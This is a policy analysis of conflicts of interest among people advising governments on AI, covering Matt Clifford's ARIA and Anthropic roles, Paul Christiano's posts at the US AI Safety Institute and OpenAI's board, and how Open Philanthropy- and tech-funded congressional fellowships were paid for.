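An unnamed industry source made a better criticism, supporting entrepreneurs' involvement in policy but objecting that the government let one investor write the plan and then accepted all 50 recommendations the day it came out. A register of interests could not have resolved this objection, but the public would have had less reason to worry about the author's holdings if ministers had asked people without technology investments to review the plan before accepting it.

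### Anthropic and ARIA

Clifford left the adviser's post in 2025. In 2026 he also gave up his executive job at Entrepreneur First for a one-day-a-week non-executive role, according to de la Maza's *Matt Clifford Steps Down from EF Executive Role*. On 2 September he announced that he was joining Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America. The Stack reported that he would be part of a 70-person policy and global affairs team. He intended to remain chair of ARIA.

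Figueiredo (2026), in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, reported that Anthropic said Clifford would recuse himself from any ARIA matter involving the company. ARIA and the business department, which had absorbed DSIT, had agreed to this. ARIA's executive would continue to decide on purchases and programme spending.

The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* cites reporting by Sifted, a technology news site, that ARIA had commercial licences with Anthropic and other AI providers. ARIA's chair would therefore work for one of its suppliers. Anthropic said that Clifford had played no part in the commercial discussions and could not see them, because ARIA's executive, with help from outside lawyers, had conducted them behind an "ethical wall", a barrier that keeps information from people with a conflict of interest.

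These safeguards dealt fairly well with the licence but were less suited to the rest of the chair's job. A chair leads the board that supervises the executive, so the people negotiating with Anthropic would know that their chair worked there even if he never mentioned it. ARIA also funds a lot of AI research, and he could hardly oversee that work without learning about promising results that might interest his employer. If he had withdrawn from everything that could matter to an AI developer, he would have missed much of ARIA's work on one of its main subjects. ARIA's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2024) covers potential as well as realised interests, so this kind of objection fell within its rules.

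Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and how the government would stop commercially valuable information from passing from ARIA to Anthropic. She also asked whether the government would ever decide that a conflict was too serious for recusal to resolve and that the person had to change roles. The published British terms for Hogarth and Clifford set no such limit.

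Clifford resigned from ARIA on 7 September. Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, quotes him as saying he did not want the new job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work". The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, and both accounts could be true. The Next Web wrote that "Parliament" had disagreed with the department within days, but this overstates what happened, because neither house had voted on the matter.

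Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, asked Clifford to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, and he agreed, with "appropriate safeguards" in place. The conflict that led to his resignation would continue for another two months. An interim chair would have avoided this, though ARIA might have found a second change of leadership disruptive.

On the day Clifford resigned, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to Reynolds. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Byrne asked when Clifford had told the minister about the job, what the arrangement with Anthropic contained and whether the government would publish its assessments. The first question matters because Clifford had completed his first term as ARIA chair only in August. The answer would show whether ministers knew about Anthropic when they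 agreed to keep him on, and so accepted the conflict in advance.

Byrne asked for an answer by 11 September and Onwurah by 18 September. Neither committee appears to have published a reply by early October 2026.

Neither MP asked in these letters about Clifford's post at UK AISI. In January 2026 ARIA still listed him as vice-chair of the institute's advisory board, but the entry may have been out of date, because it also listed him as an adviser to the Prime Minister, a role he had already left. If he was still on the board when he joined Anthropic, this conflict was more direct than the one at ARIA, because an Anthropic executive was advising the public body that tests Anthropic's models.

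### A future employer and a present shareholding

Once Clifford joined Anthropic, his employer had an interest in ARIA's work. His earlier government posts raise a different possibility, that an official may favour a company because he hopes to work there later.

An official can declare a shareholding and its value as of a particular date, and the department can decide what to do about it, including whether he should sell. A possible future job is harder to declare because the prospect may not arise until a recruiter calls, and even then there may be nothing on paper for months. A department can require the official to declare job talks as soon as they start, take him off work that affects the company, and make him wait before he joins. Clifford's terms as adviser required him to tell the permanent secretary in advance about new appointments that might affect his duties. Unlike the American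 statute on financial interests, they did not expressly mention job negotiations.

Another concern is the knowledge Clifford would bring to Anthropic, which was hiring him to deal with governments. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution. A duty of confidentiality protects documents and secrets, but it protects much less against a former adviser who knows which officials worry about a policy and which argument will persuade them.

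Rishi Sunak, who had appointed Clifford as his summit representative, needed advice from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments before becoming a paid senior adviser to Anthropic. The committee considered his case under the rules for former ministers in *Business Appointment Application* (2025). Clifford had never been a minister, and the separate rules for civil servants do not clearly cover direct appointees. The business department assessed how Clifford's job at Anthropic would affect ARIA, but it is unclear whether anyone assessed how the job related to what he had learned as Starmer's adviser.

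None of this is evidence of how Clifford behaved at the summit. He joined Anthropic almost three years later, after two more government roles and a change of prime minister, and no public evidence suggests that he was discussing a job there in 2023. The Next Web found no allegation that he acted improperly. An adviser who deals with every large AI company will get to know people at all of them, and one may reasonably want to hire him later. To show that the prospect of a job influenced him in 2023, a critic would need evidence of talks at the time or of a decision that favoured Anthropic over its rivals. The testing agreement he described to MPs that November applied to Anthropic and eight other companies.

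## Paul Christiano and the reported staff objections at NIST

In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign because the US AI Safety Institute was about to appoint Paul Christiano. They reportedly objected to his beliefs and to how the government was hiring him. VentureBeat did not mention his closest tie to a frontier developer, a seat on the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors. He held that seat until April.

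### OpenAI, the Alignment Research Center and Anthropic's trust

Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and ran its language model alignment team. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. After leaving, he founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit whose evaluation team became METR, and in 2023 he joined the advisory board of Britain's Taskforce. In May 2024 he wrote on his website that he "previously ran" the centre, so he had apparently given up its leadership by then, but he did not say when.

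Christiano's tie to Anthropic was more recent. In 2023 the company named him one of the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it had set up so that its directors would not answer only to investors.

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, and the directors choose and supervise the chief executive. Anthropic created a class of shares, Class T, and gave all of them to the Trust. These shares let the trustees elect and remove some of the directors, and that number was due to grow to a majority of the board within four years. The shares carry only a very small financial claim, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by lawyers who worked on the design.

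Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". Their job was to deal with long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders had good reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks. The company did not expect them to intervene in everyday business.

Christiano's seat as an Anthropic trustee was a professional tie and, by Anthropic's account, not a financial one. It could still have affected his judgement in a government job that involved testing Anthropic's models. If government testers found a dangerous ability that the company had missed, the finding would embarrass the leaders he had recently helped to oversee and, to some extent, the trustees. Christiano might also be harder on the company than other testers, because he had spent months thinking about what could go wrong there.

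Christiano's seat on the Trust may have carried less power than it seems to. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024) pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or change the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the majority required. The Trust did use its main power in 2024, when Anthropic announced in *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* that it had appointed Kreps, a software executive, as a director. It is unclear whether Christiano had any part in choosing him.

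Anthropic later added a note to its public list of trustees saying that Christiano stepped down in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US institute. The note appears in the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post, along with a press report that Christiano confirmed by email that he had resigned before starting the new job. According to the note, Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had left in December 2023 to "preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. Anthropic did not use that phrase about Christiano, but he plainly had to leave, because nobody could credibly test a company's models for the government while helping to choose its board.

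### What VentureBeat reported

VentureBeat cited "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", all anonymous, who claimed that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. VentureBeat called the post crucial but non-political. One source alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process and that nobody had known about it until that day. VentureBeat also wrote that the decision "was said to come directly" from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, but did not identify who said so.

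According to VentureBeat, employees feared that Christiano's association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's "objectivity and integrity". Longtermism is the view that decisions made now should give heavy weight to humanity's long-term future. Many longtermists prioritize preventing human extinction, which they think advanced AI could cause.

The reported objection was about Christiano's outlook and the hiring process. VentureBeat did not report any complaint at NIST about shares or about his former employer, OpenAI, which the article does not mention. The article is not evidence that NIST scientists thought Christiano was too close to the AI industry. If anything, they seem to have feared that he would exaggerate the dangers of the industry's products.

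NIST staff already had some reason to be suspicious of a quick and quiet decision. In December 2023, House Science Committee members from both parties had criticised the agency's lack of transparency about planned research grants, including a possible one to RAND, an organisation VentureBeat linked to effective altruism. The AI Safety Institute was also so small that one senior appointment could shape a large part of its work. On the day the article appeared, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer announced that the institute would receive up to $10 million.

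The only named person who commented on the appointment was Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, and he took neither side. Under President Biden's executive order on AI, NIST had to examine whether models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Kaushik thought Christiano "extremely qualified" for this work. He also said that NIST had always done careful, well-grounded measurement and that tests for hypothetical risks were "uncharted territory". He said he understood why its scientists would be apprehensive, and he hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it made some of the best of them leave.

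Kaushik was less concerned about the speed, writing on X that a quick hire "should be celebrated not frowned upon" because the executive order set tight deadlines. This is a good answer to the complaint about speed, but not to the complaint that staff knew nothing about the process. The department could have hired Christiano quickly and still told the scientists who would be working with him.

### How much the report proves

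VentureBeat said its sources had direct knowledge but did not say they worked at NIST. Some readers concluded that the sources probably did not work there, since a reporter would normally want to mention it. The inference is reasonable but not very strong, because an employee worried about being caught might have asked the reporter to leave it out.

The article also doesn't state how many people threatened to resign. It could have been twenty scientists or two, and two unhappy employees would be ordinary in an agency of NIST's size. VentureBeat nevertheless presented the episode as an "internal crisis".

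The timing is another reason for caution. One source claimed that nobody knew about the hire until the day of the article. If so, staff learned about it, became outraged and threatened to resign within hours. That is possible, but people often say things on the day of bad news that they do not act on later. If not, word got out earlier and the source exaggerated the secrecy.

VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Christiano and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, for comment, but published before any of them replied. Its tone was unsympathetic. It said that many people regarded effective altruism as "a cult-like group", and called the movement's best-known donor, the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, a "jailbird". None of this makes the report false, but a reporter already suspicious of the movement may have been less inclined to ask how many people were upset.

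Later coverage made the story sound bigger without adding evidence. A week later, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described "a mutiny brewing" at NIST and credited VentureBeat. In April, Ars Technica referred to "rumors" of staff opposition and traced them to the same VentureBeat article, which it called "controversial". The long excerpt in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* names no objector and reports no resignation, although the Ars Technica piece was written after the department had confirmed the appointment.

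Kaushik's comments do not confirm the objections either. He spoke of the apprehension NIST scientists "would be having", which suggests that he was responding to what the reporter had told him. All the public evidence for a staff revolt therefore seems to come from VentureBeat's anonymous sources. Their accounts are probably enough to show that some people in or near NIST were unhappy about the appointment, but they do not show that the unhappiness was widespread or that anyone seriously intended to leave.

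### The April 2024 appointment

Raimondo went ahead in mid-April, naming Christiano head of AI safety and appointing four other senior staff. In the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, she said that the institute needed "the top talent our nation has to offer" and that she had chosen people who were the best in their fields, but she did not mention the reported objections.

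Christiano's job was to design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on capabilities that could threaten national security. He would also advise on how to conduct such tests and reduce the risks they revealed. These duties are a partial reason to doubt that an effective altruist would divert NIST from present harms to speculative ones, as some feared. The President had already told the Commerce Department to examine severe risks, so a head of AI safety with no link to the movement would have had much the same assignment.

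Christiano also did not run the whole institute. Kelly was its director, and Elham Tabassi had been its chief technology officer since February. The others Raimondo named that day included Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who was to make sure the institute heard from civil society groups, and Mark Latonero, who had worked on NIST's existing guidance on AI risk. A leadership team with varied backgrounds was a sensible response to any staff worry that one outlook would dominate, whether or not Raimondo intended it as one.

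Much of the press reaction was about a podcast recorded in 2023, in which Christiano's remarks were more qualified than the coverage suggested. He put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves people dead at 10 to 20 per cent, and roughly estimated the overall chance of doom "shortly after you have AI systems that are human level" at 50 per cent. The Daily Beast shortened the second estimate to a 50/50 chance of AI "wiping out humanity", which is a much stronger claim. SiliconANGLE (2024) later reported that he had put the chance of doom at "50/50", and Ars Technica called him a "so-called 'AI doomer'" whose appointment might encourage unscientific thinking.

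A commenter on *AI #55*, a March 2024 roundup of AI news, raised a doubt about Christiano that was unrelated to his pessimism. The commenter considered him the best of the best in technical safety work but wondered whether he should be a manager at all. That is an ordinary question about a senior hire, and it was probably at least as relevant to the institute's success as his estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe.

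### Which matters could have required recusal

American ethics rules would have treated Christiano's four organisations differently, depending on how recently he had served each one and whether he still had any interest in it.

| Organisation | Christiano's link | Under the one-year impartiality rule | What could have lasted longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employee, 2017 to 2021 | Expired before his appointment | Any shares or similar stake, for as long as he kept them |
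| Anthropic | Trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust until April 2024 | Probably until April 2025 | Any shares, though the Trust was meant to exclude them |
| Alignment Research Center | Founder and former head | For a year after his last role ended | A continuing seat on its board |
| METR | Launched the project from which it grew | Possibly, if he had served it within the past year | A continuing role |

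Anthropic is the clearest case, because the impartiality rule covers former trustees as well as former employees. The Trust is legally separate from Anthropic, so a lawyer could argue that Christiano had served only the Trust. But the Trust exists to help govern Anthropic, and a reasonable person would probably not care about the legal distinction. Even if the lawyer were right, Christiano could have raised his seat on the Trust as a possible conflict under the rule's catch-all clause.

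Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial reference page, lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 as the first models that the American and British AI safety institutes tested together, in late 2024. Christiano had left Anthropic's trust less than a year earlier, so he should presumably have stayed out of the Claude tests or obtained clearance.

It is unclear whether Christiano took part in the Claude tests, or whether anyone formally cleared him to do so. The agency could easily have justified clearing him, because he was one of very few people who had run such tests before.

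His old job would no longer have mattered for the OpenAI tests, but any remaining stake in the company would have. The criminal statute on financial interests has no one-year limit, and without a waiver it would have barred him from any test that could directly affect the value of such a stake. Byline Times asked the British government in 2023 whether he had a stake and received no answer.

METR and the Alignment Research Center would have posed a conflict of interest only if they had dealings with the institute, for example if it had hired METR to run a test.

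The government published very little about this when it appointed him. Its press release and NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), his official biography, both mention the Alignment Research Center, METR and OpenAI, which he had left three years before. Neither mentions his finances, any recusal or his position on Anthropic's trust, which he had given up that month.

These omissions are poor evidence that officials ignored the problem, since recusals and clearances are often not put in writing. Nominees who need Senate confirmation sign ethics agreements that the public can read, but Christiano's post did not need confirmation. He may have filed a financial disclosure form that anyone could request, or a confidential one, depending on his pay and the terms of his post. Neither document indicates which form he filed.

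The department could have addressed Christiano's tie to Anthropic in a sentence or two. It could have announced that he had left the Trust and would take no part in tests of Anthropic's models until April 2025, or that it had cleared him to take part because nobody else could do the work. Neither statement would have revealed anything about his private finances.

### Is a belief a conflict of interest?

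Christiano's views on AI did not require him to recuse himself from any matter under U.S. conflict-of-interest rules, but the concern that staff reportedly raised could still have been reasonable.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes a lot of judgement because scientists have not agreed how to do it, so a tester's views on AI risk can affect the work. Suppose, with invented figures, that novices with a search engine correctly answer 40 per cent of a set of questions about making a toxin, and novices with a new model answer 48 per cent. A tester who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may call the difference an early warning, while one who thinks such fears are overblown may call it noise. They may also choose different tests. An institute with $10 million cannot test for everything, and money it spends testing whether a model can copy itself is not available for studying bias or fraud.

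However, Christiano's belief that models might be very dangerous is not the same as a conflict of interest. An adviser who owns shares in an AI company gains if the tests favour it, whether or not its model is safe, so his private interest can conflict with his public duty. Christiano would not obviously have gained anything if a model turned out to be dangerous. His job was to find out how dangerous models were, and his belief was an opinion on that question. It could have been wrong, and it could have made him a worse tester, but that would be a complaint about his judgement, which other scientists could check by looking at his methods.

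His views were also public. Governments make officials declare their shares because the public couldn't otherwise see them, but anyone could listen to the podcast, decide that Christiano was too pessimistic and read his results with that in mind.

A rule against strong opinions would be hard to apply fairly. A scientist who regards AI catastrophe as science fiction also has a settled view, and may design tests that miss real dangers. If NIST had excluded people with either view, it would have been left with those who had thought very little about the subject. One Slashdot commenter compared Christiano to a security guard, whose job is not to assume that every visitor is friendly. Another replied that too much pessimism is as bad as too much optimism. The second commenter is right, which is a reason to hire optimists alongside Christiano.

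Effective altruism is harder to classify than an ordinary opinion because it is also a network of people and organisations. VentureBeat had previously reported on its adherents at RAND and Anthropic. Christiano might have trusted Anthropic's safety claims too readily because he knew and agreed with the people making them, or given work to METR because he had started it. Those would be conflicts of interest, but they come from loyalty to particular organisations, and the rules on professional ties can address many of them without anyone asking what he believes. They are also nearly the opposite of the reported fear, since a tester loyal to Anthropic would be too easy on at least one developer.

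If staff worried that Christiano would find danger everywhere, NIST had better remedies than recusal, which would have excluded him from the whole job. It could decide before each test what result would count as dangerous, publish its methods where security allowed, and ask people who disagreed with him to review the conclusions. Kaushik similarly told VentureBeat that Commerce's leaders had to ensure that any appointment stayed true to NIST's methodology.

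### Collin Burns and the objection to Anthropic ties

Christiano stayed on after the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and later served as a senior technical adviser. The next reported objection to someone from an AI company came from the administration rather than the staff.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that Burns was still being onboarded, and that a department official thanked him and said it had decided to go in a different direction. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to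 Anthropic.

If Straight Arrow News is right, this objection was about a professional tie, whereas the one to Christiano was about his outlook. Officials who objected to "ties to Anthropic" may have thought that a director who had recently worked for the company could not fairly supervise tests of its models, which would be a serious conflict-of-interest concern. They may also have simply disliked the company. The department's public explanation does not make clear which.

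Recusal would have been more awkward for Burns than for Christiano in 2024, because a director is responsible for all of CAISI's tests. A deputy could have handled Anthropic's models for a year, but that would have kept the director away from one of the most important companies.

Choosing someone from outside the industry did not give CAISI stable leadership. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* reports that Fall resigned in July after about three months. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) quotes a Commerce spokesperson as saying that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run CAISI in the meantime.

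### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced that Christiano was joining its board. He would also sit on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety throughout OpenAI, and attend meetings of the company's own board as a non-voting observer. (Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, which slightly overstates his position at the company.)

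The Foundation said Christiano was still a senior technical adviser at CAISI, while Axios wrote that he had "served" there. The Foundation is probably right, because it stated in a footnote to its announcement that he "will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". He would not need to recuse himself if he had already left the government.

This conflict was far more direct than anything VentureBeat's sources had alleged. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and because Christiano is a director of the foundation, the criminal statute would treat that stake as his own interest even if he owned no shares himself. The law presumably required his recusal from OpenAI matters.

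The second part of the recusal is sensible too, because tests of rivals' models also affect OpenAI, just as they would have affected the value of Hogarth's Anthropic shares. But by withdrawing from all evaluations, Christiano gave up the work the government had hired him to do. He could presumably still advise on general standards, although a standard for frontier models affects only a handful of companies, including OpenAI.

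Recusal also does not address what he already knows. According to the Foundation, he worked on evaluating frontier models at both the US institute and CAISI. He may therefore have learned about weaknesses in other companies' models that those companies never made public. He would be bound to keep this information confidential, but he would still know it when OpenAI's safety committee discusses how OpenAI's models compare with theirs.

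Christiano (2026) was as open about his outlook in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published the same day, as he had been on the podcast. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he wrote that he was joining because OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. This makes it hard to argue that he had become uncritical of the company. He did not mention his government post, whether OpenAI would pay him or whether he held any equity.

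Two days earlier, Matt Clifford had resigned as chair of ARIA after MPs objected to him holding a public post while working at Anthropic. Christiano's government post was more junior than Clifford's, and he was joining a non-profit board with a duty to oversee safety, not taking a job in government relations. But CAISI exists partly to test models like OpenAI's, while ARIA only bought services from Anthropic and funded research that might interest it.

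## Policy fellows paid by Open Philanthropy and technology companies

In 2023, some of the people advising Congress and federal agencies on AI were policy fellows, specialists who join an office for a year or two and are paid by an outside organisation rather than the government. Politico published two investigations of the practice that year. The first, in October, covered fellows funded by Open Philanthropy, which funds much AI safety research. The second, in December, covered congressional fellows supported by companies including Microsoft and Google. Critics of Open Philanthropy alleged ties to AI developers, but most of those ties were to the funder itself rather than to the fellows. The technology companies' money went much more directly to fellows' pay.

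### How a fellowship works

Government offices rarely match what technology companies pay, and an engineer with no policy experience is a risky hire. A fellowship avoids both problems because a non-profit finds, trains and pays the specialist.

Remco Zwetsloot, who runs the Horizon Institute for Public Service, described its fellowship in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time training in how policymaking works. They then talk to congressional offices, agencies and think tanks to find a good match. When a fellow and a host agree, Horizon funds the fellow to work there full time for a year or two. Most fellows received a base salary of $105,000, and junior ones, mainly recent graduates, received $70,000.

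Horizon helps match fellows with host offices but does not assign fellows to them. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), fellows decide which hosts to pursue, and the host supervises and directs their work.

A funder can influence what a host office works on without giving any instructions, because the office gets a full-time specialist for free. Suppose a senator has one aide for all of technology policy. If a foundation will pay for an AI specialist and nobody will pay for a privacy specialist, the office will probably do more on AI, even if the fellow is completely independent.

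### From Open Philanthropy to Horizon

The programme began inside Open Philanthropy. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for a first group of 15 fellows, or about $190,000 each, although the sum also covered running costs and grants to some of the hosts. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, also lists the grant in its records.

Only five of the 15 fellows went into government. Two worked in Congress, one for Senator Martin Heinrich and one for a Senate subcommittee on space and science. The other three joined the Defense Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The remaining ten went to think tanks and other non-profits.

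Horizon then became a separate organisation, with Open Philanthropy as its first funder. By October 2023 Politico had counted more than a dozen Open Philanthropy-funded AI fellows in Washington, again including some at think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators for AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. Another worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced a plan to license AI. Others were at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

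Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". "Covertly" is hard to justify, at least for the first group, because Open Philanthropy's website names every fellow and host. Lazzaro also quotes a more serious charge from Politico, that the fellows belonged to a network pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks. Critics feared this focus would distract Congress from more immediate rules that would restrict technology companies.

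If that is right, the developers would benefit from the fellows' work even if no developer had paid for it. But the benefit depends on the fellows steering their offices in that direction, and Lazzaro gives no example of a fellow who changed or blocked a bill. The number and seniority of the offices are weaker evidence, because they show only that the fellows had an opportunity to influence policy.

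### The alleged chain to OpenAI and Anthropic

The most frequently cited link is a grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit. In *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy announced that it would give OpenAI $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the money itself.

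Open Philanthropy gave the grant to OpenAI, so the grant does not connect OpenAI to the fellows' pay. Unlike an investment, a grant earns the giver nothing when the recipient does well. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, before the first fellowship grant. Open Philanthropy may have wanted its former grantee to look good, but this would be a weak reason to interfere with a Senate aide's work.

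On the same page, Open Philanthropy disclosed closer personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. From August 2017, Open Philanthropy generally left such relationships out of its public accounts of grants.

The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic, where Daniela, Karnofsky's wife, became president. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025 to work on its safety policy.

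This marriage is a much better reason for concern than the OpenAI grant, because Karnofsky's household presumably gains when Anthropic does well. A federal official in his position would have to stay out of decisions about the company. But he was not one of the fellows, and they had no share in his household's finances.

Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. In 2023, therefore, a man with a stake in a frontier developer was a main source of the money that paid people to advise Congress on AI. This is the strongest financial link in the chain, but it connects Anthropic only to the funder, not to the fellows. For his investment to affect a fellow's advice, the fellow would have to know what helped Anthropic and have some reason to provide it. Alternatively, the programme could favour applicants who already agreed with Moskovitz about AI. This is more plausible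 and requires no dishonesty, but it would have the same effect if he owned no shares, so the concern is about intellectual commitment rather than financial interest.

Open Philanthropy's record of the 2022 fellowship grant does not mention OpenAI or Anthropic. A senator's aide reading it would have learned who funded the fellowship, but not that the funder's leaders had ties to companies the senator might want to regulate.

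Lazzaro reports that Blumenthal's fellow had worked at OpenAI immediately before coming to Congress. This direct tie to a frontier developer would have existed whoever paid the fellow's salary. A licensing scheme of the kind Blumenthal proposed could have imposed large costs on OpenAI or protected it from smaller rivals. A six-year-old grant deserved less attention than whether the fellow still had a stake in the company or hoped to return, and whether Blumenthal's office had asked about either.

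### Horizon's answer

Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the project independently from the start and had a "really hands-off relationship" with Open Philanthropy. He said Horizon took no policy positions and let fellows and hosts set their own agenda. Its fundraising policy required it to refuse money from donors who seemed to want specific policy outcomes.

He also disputed that former employees of AI companies would necessarily support them, since some had become quite critical after seeing the companies from inside. He had been a contractor at OpenAI for a few months himself. His point is fair, but a former employee who criticizes a company can still own shares in it.

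The fellows' subjects partly support Zwetsloot. His examples included checking AI tools for fairness, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia, and one fellow had helped run a federal programme that gave out free COVID tests and masks. None of this looks like a campaign about runaway AI. But he chose the examples, and the fellows in Schumer's circle were working on the subject that worried the critics.

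The fundraising policy sensibly protects against a donor who wants a particular clause in a bill, but it protects less against one who wants more people in government who take certain risks seriously, because such a donor never needs to ask for an outcome. Open Philanthropy had also chosen the fields fellows would work in. Its advertisement, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, invited applications to work on "high-priority emerging technologies, especially AI and biotechnology".

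Horizon also depended heavily on its first funder. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists a single Good Ventures grant of $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent non-profit. An organisation this dependent would think carefully before annoying its main donor, even if the donor never interfered.

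Grantable records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, of which Good Ventures gave about 39 per cent. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage funds for individual donors and need not name them in the filings. Nearly half of Horizon's recorded money could therefore have come from donors whom outsiders cannot identify. fundsforNGOs, a fundraising website, reports that Horizon accepts no corporate or government funding, but that rule would still allow donations from an individual who had made a fortune at an AI company.

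### The fellows supported by Microsoft and Google

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) ran a separate fellowship. *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors*, a September 2023 notice from the law firm Akin Gump, describes six scientists who had joined Senate offices for a year to help them understand AI. The scientists had previously worked at universities, federal agencies and technology companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Google.

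On 3 December Politico reported that technology companies were helping to pay for the fellows. The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* summarised the charge, which was that companies were indirectly paying the fellows' salaries and might soon be affected by the resulting laws.

Two of the senators closest to Schumer's AI work, Heinrich and Mike Rounds, had fellows from both programmes.

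| Host in autumn 2023 | Fellow funded by Open Philanthropy | AAAS AI fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Martin Heinrich | Yes | Yes |
| Sen. Mike Rounds | Yes | Yes |
| Sen. Todd Young | Yes | None reported |
| Sen. Richard Blumenthal | Yes | None reported |
| Sens. Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly and Ron Wyden | None reported | Yes, one each |
| Senate Commerce and House Science Committees | Yes | None reported |
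| Senate Banking Committee | None reported | Yes |
| Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security | Yes | Not part of the programme |

The funding created a financial tie between AI developers and the people advising on AI law. Google owns DeepMind, and Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer. Their money supported the fellows through one intermediary, AAAS, and the companies' interest is clear from that funding alone.

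The intermediary provided some protection. A company that gives to a scientific society does not hire the fellow and cannot dismiss one whose advice it dislikes. When several companies contribute, fellows also have less reason to feel grateful to any one of them, and the companies' interests may differ. But the companies share an interest in avoiding costly regulation, and a fellow who hopes for a job in the industry already has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A fellow who had come from Microsoft or Google could also be subsidized by a former employer.

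The two programmes may also have shared money. The *Horizon Institute for Public Service* entry in Impala, another database of non-profits, lists grants from Horizon of $150,000 to AAAS and $240,000 to TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices. The entry does not state the grants' purpose, so they are not evidence that Horizon paid any of the six.

### Which ethics rules applied

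Section 209, the American ban on outside salaries for government work, applies only to the executive branch and has exceptions even there. Lazzaro says the fellowships are legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits cover salaries in agencies and on Capitol Hill. The Act plausibly covers placements in agencies, which can use it to borrow staff from universities and non-profits, but it is less likely to cover placements in a senator's office, which is not an agency.

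Under Senate rules, an outsider who works full time in a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct, and a supervisor must report who pays that person and how much. The supervisor could list Horizon or AAAS as the payer, in which case the ethics committee would learn little from the report about the donors behind them.

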